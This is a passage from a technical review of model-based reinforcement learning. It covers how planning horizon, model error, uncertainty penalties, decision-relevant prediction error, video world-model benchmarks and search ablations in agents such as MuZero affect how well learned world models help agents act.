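The first part of the bound accounts for the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second accounts for the loss from errors in the model. It falls with n, the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and rises with γ, partly because |Π|, the number of policies that could be the best, rises too. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest reward, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The bound explains why the best horizon grows with the amount of data, but it is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For example, when R_max = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the first part alone is 98, and the largest possible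 loss is 100.

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. Although γ_eval was 0.99, the best γ for planning averaged less than about 0.65. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem.

The same pattern appeared in tree search with an exact simulator. In RockSample, a test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. With few simulations, the search can only roughly estimate what follows each action, so it behaves like a planner with an inaccurate model.

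A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, which means planning in a model built from part of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. In the random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. It is less reliable with very little data, because the model used for scoring is then inaccurate too.

More recent theory also supports limiting the planning horizon. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) found in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may be especially helpful when the agent can't observe the full state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation, but only under a relaxed definition of exploitation.

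### Stopping where the model is unreliable

A single horizon for the whole task can be too long in some states and too short in others. A robot's model may predict free movement well and collisions badly, for example. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network to estimate how much model error would build up over h steps from each state:

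E(s, h) = w(s) + γE(s′, h − 1)

Here w(s) is the error of a one-step prediction from state s, and s′ is the next real state. The formula has the same form as a value function, with errors in place of rewards, so the agent can learn it from stored experience without extra trials. AdaMVE estimates the value of a state with rollouts of several lengths and averages the results, weighting each length in proportion to exp(−E / 0.01), where E is the error for that length. If the errors for zero, one and two steps are 0, 0.01 and 0.05, the weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

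Xiao and colleagues tested AdaMVE in a maze with four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three of them but predicted random positions in the fourth. With a fixed horizon of five steps, learning diverged. AdaMVE stopped using rollouts in the fourth room and learned faster than a model-free method. But when the agent had to learn its model during training, AdaMVE was no better than the methods it was meant to improve on, because its error estimates became outdated as the model changed. It outperformed them only after the researchers trained the model on only the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors.

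*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to MBPO. Its method, MACURA, ends a rollout as soon as the disagreement among the ensemble's networks passes a threshold, or after 10 steps. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the standard simulated robots, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of Soft Actor-Critic. Part of the gain came from exploration, though. Unlike MBPO, MACURA added random variation to its actions in the real environment, and removing this variation made it much worse on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot.

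MACURA also needs some tuning, because designers have to set a factor in its threshold for each task. If the factor is too high, the policy exploits the model, but setting it too low also makes learning unstable, probably because the remaining rollouts are too similar.

Disagreement also misses errors that arise because the models are too small to fit the data. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles of small networks on a wavy curve that was too complicated for them to fit. With plenty of data, the networks agreed on the same wrong answer. A network that also predicted the size of its own errors showed where it was inaccurate. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast, planning with a model that was too small badly damaged learning, but the agent learned efficiently when it gave less weight to predictions with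 large expected errors. Abbas and colleagues suggest combining predicted error with ensemble disagreement.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Instead of ending a rollout, an agent can continue it and subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. This approach is common in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't discover its mistakes by acting. MOPO, a method from 2020, trains a policy on the reward

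r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, draws a sharp boundary. If the networks in its ensemble disagree by more than a threshold about the result of an action, the rollout moves to an absorbing state with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay where the data are plentiful.

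In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, suppose u equals the standard deviation of the predictions and λ is 3. The penalty lowers the value of the best familiar plan from 1.2 to 0.9 and that of the best unfamiliar plan from 2.2 to −0.8, so the planner now makes the right choice. But if one of the unfamiliar plans is really worth 3, its penalized value will be about 0, and the planner will probably miss it.

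For an agent that is still collecting data, this drawback can be permanent, because the penalty discourages exploration, the opposite of Dyna-Q+'s bonus. Frauenknecht and colleagues criticize M2AC, an earlier variant of MBPO that penalizes uncertainty, because its penalty can discourage the agent from visiting the states where it most needs data. A penalty is also only as good as its error estimate, so it misses mistakes that every network in the ensemble shares.

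### Correcting the model

These remedies all limit how an agent uses a flawed model. The model can also be trained for long rollouts. A model normally learns to predict the next state from a real one, but in a rollout it predicts from its own previous output. Erin Talvitie proposed training models on their own outputs as well as on real states, which Janner and colleagues cite as an alternative to short rollouts. RoboJEPA's training on ten-step rollouts is a 2026 example of training for long predictions.

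Training a model on its own predictions is slower because of the extra predictions, and it can make the model less accurate in other ways. Suppose a cart is really at position 2.0, the model predicts 2.2, and a push then moves the real cart to 3.0. The model is then trained to predict that the same push moves a cart from 2.2 to 3.0. This corrects the error in the rollout, but the prediction is wrong for a cart that really is at 2.2, which the push would move to 3.2.

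Researchers can also let a policy exploit the model and then train the model on the policy's real-world failures. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy was trained in a world model to pick up a box. In one simulated rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. The researchers ran such policies on the real robot, where the box couldn't move to the hand by itself, and trained the model further on the results. The corrected model no longer produced either effect. This method requires a robot that can safely carry out a bad policy, and it corrects only the errors that a policy has already exploited.

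## Which prediction errors harm decisions

The world model's false prediction that the box would slide toward the robot's hand ruined the robot's plans, but an error in the floor's color would have done no harm. Standard training doesn't account for this difference, because it reduces the average error over all recorded steps and predicted variables, while a decision may depend on a few of those variables or on an event that is rare in the data. Suppose a robot picks up a key in 5 of 1,000 recorded steps. A model that never predicts a pickup but gets every other step right is correct on 99.5% of steps, but a planner that uses it will never find a way through a locked door that needs the key.

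### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximizes the likelihood a model assigns to the recorded next states, but planning maximizes reward, and a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a higher reward. They collected 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, ran the PETS planner with each, and compared likelihood with reward. Models with higher likelihood on test data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when the test data covered the whole range of states.

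They also took a cart-pole model with which planning earned a reward of 176, close to the expert level of about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Planning with the altered model earned only 98, even though its likelihood was slightly better than before. This shows that likelihood can miss a serious fault, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately searched for one.

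One proposed remedy gives more weight to training examples that are close to an expert's trajectory. This helped the planner learn cart-pole from smaller datasets. But the method requires a good trajectory in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find. Models trained only on points very near that trajectory did worse, because the planner's random variation took the cart into states their training data didn't cover.

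### Value equivalence

Another approach is to train the model only on what planning will use. For a policy π and a value function v, a planner computes

T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]

over the actions a that π might choose and the next states s′ that might follow. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same result for every policy and value function in the set, in every state. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment is good enough for planning with that set, whatever else it gets wrong.

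Suppose the door in the corridor is open half the time and, independently, red half the time and blue otherwise. An open door is worth 5 and a closed one 0, so walking is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25. A model that always predicts a red door, but predicts an open one half the time, also gives 2.25. It gets the color wrong on half of all visits, but this never affects the choice between walking and taking the coin.

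Ignoring details that don't affect decisions, such as color, is useful when a model is too small to predict everything. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood in a four-room maze and a simple catching game, while limiting the size of the models. Value-equivalent training led to better policies in every comparison, especially with the smallest models. However, the researchers supplied the true value functions of randomly generated policies, and an agent would normally have to estimate those functions.

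Grimm and colleagues also think the principle applies to MuZero, which trains its model on rewards, values and policies. They suggest that MuZero may have done better than earlier systems of this kind because it trains on many policies and functions.

### The same total error in different places

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) directly tested whether where an error occurs matters more than its size. The agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8×8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a color and a wandering object.

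The researchers made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules, and trained seven neural networks as additional models. The same type of planner used each of the 55 models. With the 48 noisy models, it simulated all 256 sequences of four moves, scored the predicted states with the exact value function, and replanned after every move.

For each model, they measured the total error, averaged over all twelve variables, and the *decision-relevant prediction error*:

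DRPE = average over 10 predicted steps of Σ w_j (ŝ_j − s_j)²

Here ŝ_j is the predicted value of variable j and s_j is the true one. The weight w_j reflects how much the best achievable return changes, on average, when only that variable changes, so it is zero for the distractions. The table gives five of the noisy models. Noise is measured in grid cells for relevant variables and, for the others, on a scale where each variable runs from 0 to 1.

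| Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The models in the second and last rows have nearly the same total error, differing by about 1%, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises.

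Small errors did no harm, even in relevant variables. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest cell, so noise of 0.1 cells left success at 97%. Larger noise pushed predictions into the wrong cell, more often when the planner looked further ahead.

The correlations partly reflect the experiment's design. The planner reads only the six relevant variables, so noise on the others couldn't affect it. The researchers also added so much noise to the irrelevant variables that it dominated the total error. That noise alone raised the total to as much as 1.86, while noise on the relevant variables alone never raised it above 0.14. The matched comparisons are better evidence. In 77 pairs of models with total errors within 10% of each other, differences in DRPE and in success had a correlation of 0.97.

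Among the seven trained networks, a lower DRPE did not go with a higher success rate. Both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do slightly better. The network with the lowest DRPE had learned to predict only the relevant variables, and it succeeded 4% of the time. It also took the other variables as inputs, but its predictions of them were meaningless, so its rollouts drifted away from its training data.

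Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which included very few key pickups. Its average errors were small, but after a pickup it predicted a value of 0.19 for the "carrying" variable, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every plan that went through the door therefore seemed to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. DRPE can miss this kind of error because it is also an average.

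A designer also needs to know which variables are relevant. Wang and colleagues knew this because they had built the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model, about 40% of the weight went to distractions, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. A single mistake, counting the color as relevant, weakened the correlation for the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

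### The case for predicting more

A variable that doesn't matter for one task may matter for the next. Suppose the prize is now only behind blue doors. Walking is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.125, still more than the coin. But an agent using the model that predicts only red doors calculates a value of 0 for walking and takes the coin, even though that model was good enough for the old task.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect on their grid. In a second task, the color determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. A model with noise on the color succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but only 82% in this one. A model with similar noise on another distraction stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly higher. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, likewise argues that objective mismatch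 is often tolerable for an agent with a single task but critical when the environment changes.

The theory of value equivalence supports the same conclusion. Grimm and colleagues proved that requiring a model to work for more policies or value functions can only reduce the number of adequate models, until only the true model is left. With 10 states and 2 actions, two policies and ten value functions, none a combination of the others, are enough to rule out every model but the true one. A model used for many tasks must therefore predict nearly everything about its environment.

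Engineers who use system identification try to cover the whole range of states and then use the model for any task, but Lambert and colleagues point out that this assumes practically unlimited data. Broad prediction can still help with a single task, as it did for EfficientZero and DreamerV3. A sensible compromise is to predict observations broadly and separately check the predictions of rare events that the task depends on.

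### Realistic video and task success

Developers often judge video world models by how realistic their output looks. An *open-loop* test scores a generated video, or compares it with a recording of the same actions. In a *closed-loop* test, an agent acts on the model's predictions, observes the result and predicts again. *World Model for Robot Learning* calls the closed-loop test stricter because small errors can build up and make the agent lose control.

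In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests in simulated buildings and with a simulated robot arm. A policy proposed several plans, a video model generated the outcome of each, and the agent acted on the plan with the best score. With a vision-language model as the policy, adding a video model raised success at identifying partly hidden objects from 50% to as much as 65%, and at finding the place shown in a photograph from 35% to as much as 47%. The gains in object recognition weren't all due to planning, because the agent also used the generated views as evidence of what the object was.

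The robot arm gained much less. Its success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.5% with the best video model, which is four more successes in 200 trials. A weaker policy improved from 24% to 44.7%, about the level the vision-language model had reached without a video model.

In the recognition task, the better guide to success was how closely the generated images matched what the agent would really see after its action. Their sharpness and visual appeal were a poor guide. Additional training on recorded actions and their results improved this match and raised one model's success rate from 58% to 63%. Accurate images do seem to matter, but they have to show the consequences of the particular action.

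In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.83 with human ratings but only 0.36 with success when the models were used to plan a robot's actions. The 0.36 figure is uncertain because only six models were tested on planning, on two tasks. None of them exceeded a 20% success rate on one task or 35% on the other, while a policy that acted without generating video reached 77% and 66%. *MiraBench* (2026) describes one type of failure in which the video looks good and the robot moves smoothly, but it never brings its gripper toward the target.

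*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators on 101 robot tasks. The generators received a picture and an instruction for each task, and a simulated robot then followed the robot's path extracted from each video. Physical plausibility, as scored by AI judges, had almost no correlation with task success (−0.03). The generator LTX 2.3 ranked first for plausibility and last for success, at 3.9%.

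That result may be largely due to the AI judges. Human raters put LTX 2.3 last for plausibility, and across the same 11 systems and variants, the published human ratings correlate with success at about 0.64. The step that extracts a path from the video was also unreliable, since even videos of the benchmark's own reference runs led to success only 60% of the time. Most of these generators also took no robot actions as input, so the test measured how well they could propose a plan rather than predict its outcome.

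Some newer benchmarks ignore appearance and score the choices that a model leads to. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, released in 2026, gives a model five action sequences whose real returns are already known, and picks the one for which the model predicts the most reward. The score is

regret = (best return − return of the chosen sequence) / (best return − worst return)

In one example, a robot has to press a button, and the five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Choosing the second-best gives a regret of (620 − 272) / (620 − 33), or 0.59. The test is open-loop because the model gets no new observations. In an earlier closed-loop design, a fixed policy saw only the model's images while its actions took effect in the real environment, and the score was the share of its usual return that the policy kept. Reka argued that this earlier design isolates the quality of the model, whereas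 a planner's success also depends on how much the planner exploits the model's errors.

Video models can also estimate how well a robot policy will work before anyone runs it on a robot. In *ProWorld* (2026), success rates inside the model correlated with real ones at 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models. Adding failed attempts to the training data made the estimates less optimistic. By the fitted trend, it lowered the estimated success rate of a policy that always fails in reality from 18% to 11%. Shang and colleagues found that both models they tested for this purpose also overestimated success, and they suspect that the models had overfitted to successful runs.

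## How much look-ahead adds over learning without it

Even a world model with no harmful errors is useless if the agent would act just as well without it. Researchers can measure what planning contributes by removing it piece by piece from a successful planner. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues did this with MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). MuZero uses tree search to compute training targets for its network, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions after training.

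### Removing search from MuZero

The researchers used eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The other tasks were playing Go on a 9×9 board and controlling three simulated bodies called Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

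On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%. The simplest version, which looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and always acted directly from its policy, had a median score of 46.7%. Deeper search for the training targets alone raised the median to 68.5%, and search for gathering data alone raised it to 66.7%. Using search for both raised it to 90.3%, so search after training added only the last 9.7 points. The table gives the scores of the versions that don't search after training, starting with the task where that final search helped most.

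| Task | Search for both | Search for targets | Search for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |

The effect of search varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. In Hero, the trained agent did as well without search as with it. In Go, removing search cut its win rate against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, from 72% to 40%. In Acrobot, its score fell by two thirds without search.

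These results describe performance after long training, so they don't show whether search reduces how much experience an agent needs. The one-step version still uses a model a little, though Hamrick and colleagues note that a purely model-free method could do the same job.

The search rarely had to be deep. Training with a search only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search helped in those games. In Minipacman, deeper search made the agent worse. More simulations per move during training generally raised scores, but very large numbers lowered them in many tasks.

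Extra search after training didn't help much either. With 625 simulations per move, instead of the 10 to 50 used in training, the median score across the seven tasks other than Go fell by 4.7 points. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban rose slightly. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

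Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps an agent in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moved them to new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but these agents still scored far below one trained directly on the new mazes.

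### Why search needs a good policy

In another test, the researchers replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the exact simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one that leads to the highest value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that just followed its policy.

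Since the simulator was exact, the problem had to be in the value function. It had learned mostly from states that the policy visits, so it was least reliable after actions the policy seldom takes. A search that tries every action and picks the one with the highest value will favor actions whose values are too high, just as a planner favors plans that its model overrates.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found the same weakness in MuZero's learned model. They trained agents on cart-pole, the landing game Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout. For every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a given state, they measured

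error = | Σ γᵏ r_(t+k) − Σ γᵏ r̂_(t+k) |

where r is the reward the sequence would really earn at each step and r̂ is the reward the model predicts. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. That limits what planning can achieve, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model underrates it.

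He and colleagues then gave the search a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random rollouts. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search with the learned model failed completely when no policy guided it. With the learned policy as its prior, search with enough simulations beat the policy alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true rules did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict.

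With its value network in place, however, MuZero performed substantially better with search than without it throughout training in all three tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found only a small difference in most of their tasks. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that the policies in the earlier study had already converged, leaving search little to correct. Their own comparison includes the early stages of training, when the policy is still learning what search has found. The same explanation would account for why search still mattered for Hamrick and colleagues' Go agent, and why AlphaGo Zero's network was so much weaker without it. It is plausible but untested, since the two studies used different tasks and amounts of training.

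### Replaying experience instead of simulating it

If search mainly helps an agent learn, a method that needs less computation might help as much. Many model-free agents store their real steps and train on them repeatedly, which is called *experience replay*. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, point out that this is equivalent to using a perfect model for states and actions that the agent has already experienced. A learned model is imperfect, so simulating steps from those states should usually be no better than replaying the real ones.

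Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this against SimPLe, an agent that learns to play Atari games entirely inside a learned video model, using about 100,000 real steps per game. SimPLe's developers had compared it with Rainbow, a model-free agent whose settings were meant for 50 million steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted Rainbow for the smaller amount of data. They updated it after every step instead of every fourth, started training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and counted 20 steps of real reward in each target instead of 3.

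The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

Simulated steps can also make learning unstable. Suppose an agent estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. If the agent trains only on steps from the first state to the second, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Whenever w is positive, this target is higher than the current estimate, so the agent raises w, which raises the target again. Recordings of complete episodes also contain steps out of the second state, and training on those pulls w back down. A model can keep predicting states that the agent never trains from, so nothing corrects their values.

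The argument for replay is weaker when the agent needs the result of an action it didn't take, since only a model can predict that result. MBPO uses its model this way, to predict what its current policy's actions would do in states it visited earlier.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for choosing real actions. If a model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent goes there, finds a wall and corrects the model. In a small four-room maze, agents that searched further ahead before acting needed fewer steps. The researchers also see promise in running a model backward to predict which state and action led to a known state. An error then changes the value of a state that may not exist, which does less damage than changing the value of a real one.

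### Model-free agents that learn by predicting

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, a model-free agent that matched the overall performance of EfficientZero, the tree-search agent that learns Atari games from two hours of play. EfficientZero's results had suggested that planning was the way to learn from little data. BBF instead uses a large network, trains on each batch of experience many times, and partly resets its network at intervals to avoid overfitting to its earliest experience. BBF trained for 10 hours on half of one graphics card, while EfficientZero trained for 8.5 hours on four cards and about 512 processor cores.

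BBF doesn't plan, but its training includes an extra target: the network must predict its own encodings of future observations. A very similar target improved EfficientZero, and BBF's performance dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed its prediction target. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which called BBF the best method on this test at the time, ranks prediction as less important than the larger network, the extra updates and the resets.

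Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a model's main benefit may be what the network learns by training on predictions. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict rewards, the encoding of the next state and the end of an episode. It feeds the resulting encodings to an ordinary policy and value function, and never runs a rollout when choosing an action. Under this report's definitions it is model-free, though it learns much of what a world model would.

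Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q on 118 tasks with the same settings and compared it with other agents after the same amount of experience. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, MR.Q had the highest average both from exact measurements and from images, ahead of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both use their models to plan. On five Gym running tasks, it came slightly behind a specialized model-free agent. DreamerV3 did best on Atari, with a network 40 times larger than MR.Q's, but failed to learn the control suite's dog and humanoid tasks at all.

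MR.Q did much worse on Gym and Atari when the researchers removed the prediction targets, so learning about the environment helped it. But its results show that an agent can often get that benefit without simulating anything. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q isn't equipped for tasks where rewards are very hard to find, and that researchers may need harder tests than these to see a reliable benefit from search.

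### Adding search back

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tested MR.Q with the planner from TD-MPC2, which looked three steps ahead. The planner lowered MR.Q's score in 16 of 17 tasks but raised TD-MPC2's in 12 of the 17, although the two agents' models were about equally accurate.

Chang and colleagues trace the problem to how the value function learns. Its training target is

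Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the policy would take next. When the policy controls the agent, it tries actions that Q overrates and discovers the mistake. When search controls the agent, it often takes different actions, so the overrated ones may never come up and their values stay too high. With search added, MR.Q's value function overestimated returns in nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest in the one task where search helped.

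MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in training and at the end of each rollout. For example, suppose the estimates for a familiar action run from 9 to 11, and those for an unfamiliar one run from 4 to 20, with an average of 12. A planner that uses averages picks the unfamiliar action, but one that uses the lowest estimates picks the familiar one. Using the lowest estimate resembles the penalties for uncertain predictions in model-based training, but it applies to values instead of the model's predictions.

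The table compares the agents after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older model-free agent, and the others are returns divided by 1,000. SimbaV2 is another recent model-free agent.

| Agent | Searches when acting? | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
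| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MR.Q with search | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q gains most on the humanoid with hands, the most complicated body, and slightly trails the model-free agents on the Control Suite. Some of its advantage over MR.Q may come from having ten value functions instead of two. It also needs much more computation than MR.Q. In the full comparison, the best-scoring agent on each benchmark was one that searches. BMPC, an extension of TD-MPC2, scored highest on the Control Suite, with 0.86. But MR.Q came close on Gym and the Control Suite without searching, and adding search without the extra value functions made it much worse on both.

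### Deciding when to plan

An agent can search before only some of its actions. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a small controller to choose between a fast policy and a slower planner. Each policy step takes 1 unit of time, and each planned step takes 1.5, including the time to compute it. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, so it is worthwhile only if the policy would need more than 15 steps to reach the same point.

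The controller's inputs are how uncertain the policy is, how far away the goal is and the controller's own last choice. Labiosa and Hanna tested it on five navigation and movement tasks, using a policy trained on only half of the layouts, and it beat every fixed strategy on all five. On a robot arm that had to reach around obstacles, the average penalty was 12.2 units, compared with 30.0 for always making long plans and 132.4 for never planning. On a task with a key and a locked door, the advantage was much smaller, with a penalty of 25.1 compared with 27.2 for always making medium-length plans.

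The controller planned less when planning carried a higher penalty. It also planned less when the researchers added random noise to the agent's movements, because the agent carried out each plan to the end without checking whether it was still on course.

In three of the tasks, the researchers then trained the policy on the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the controller gradually stopped planning. This supports He and colleagues' explanation of MuZero's results, in which search adds less once the policy has learned what search finds. But Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner a perfect model and paused the environment while it planned. With a learned model, the controller would also have to estimate how reliable the plan was.

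### Planning inside a network

A policy that acts without running a simulator may still work out future moves inside its network. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network is recurrent, feeding its results back into itself several times before each move. It solved unfamiliar levels, and more of the hard ones when the researchers let it run for a few extra steps before its first move.

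That behavior looks like planning, but it could have other causes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the activity of this type of network. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's planned route.

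The map became more accurate as the network ran longer. Parts of the route grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network could drop a route that led to a dead end and form another. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent often followed that route. This is good evidence that the network uses the plan. A probe alone could not show this, because it can detect information that has no effect on the agent's choices.

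Chess networks can also play very well without a search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. The chess program Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the network learned to reproduce these estimates. It then played the move to which it gave the highest estimate. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

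The network didn't search while playing, but it was trained on data that Stockfish had produced by searching. The result therefore shows how much of a search's output a network can learn to predict, but it doesn't show that a program can reach this level without any search. It also doesn't show whether the network recognizes good moves from patterns or works through possible replies internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead when run without tree search. They used puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, and replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly different position. Replacing the activity on the square where the player's next move would end, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually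 large effect on the network's choice of current move. A probe could also identify that later move with 92% accuracy. The network apparently looks ahead to some future moves before choosing, at least in short tactical sequences, but the experiment doesn't show that it compares many alternatives as a tree search does.

### Does a general agent need a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025) that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They proved this by showing how to recover the model from the agent's choices alone.

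For example, suppose an agent can return to the corridor and try the door as often as it likes. An experimenter lets it choose between two goals for 100 tries: finding the door open at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is very low and "at most k" when k is very high. If it switches when k is about 30, its behavior implies that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

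If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

| p̂ − p | ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the largest number of subgoals a goal can contain, and δ is the shortfall allowed, so the agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

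The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also be competent at every goal of the required length, including artificial ones like counting open doors. Richens and colleagues show that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because the transition probabilities can't always be recovered from their choices. The theorem also doesn't cover a specialist such as MuZero, because it pursues one goal per game and, as the theory of value equivalence would suggest, can ignore everything that doesn't affect its score.

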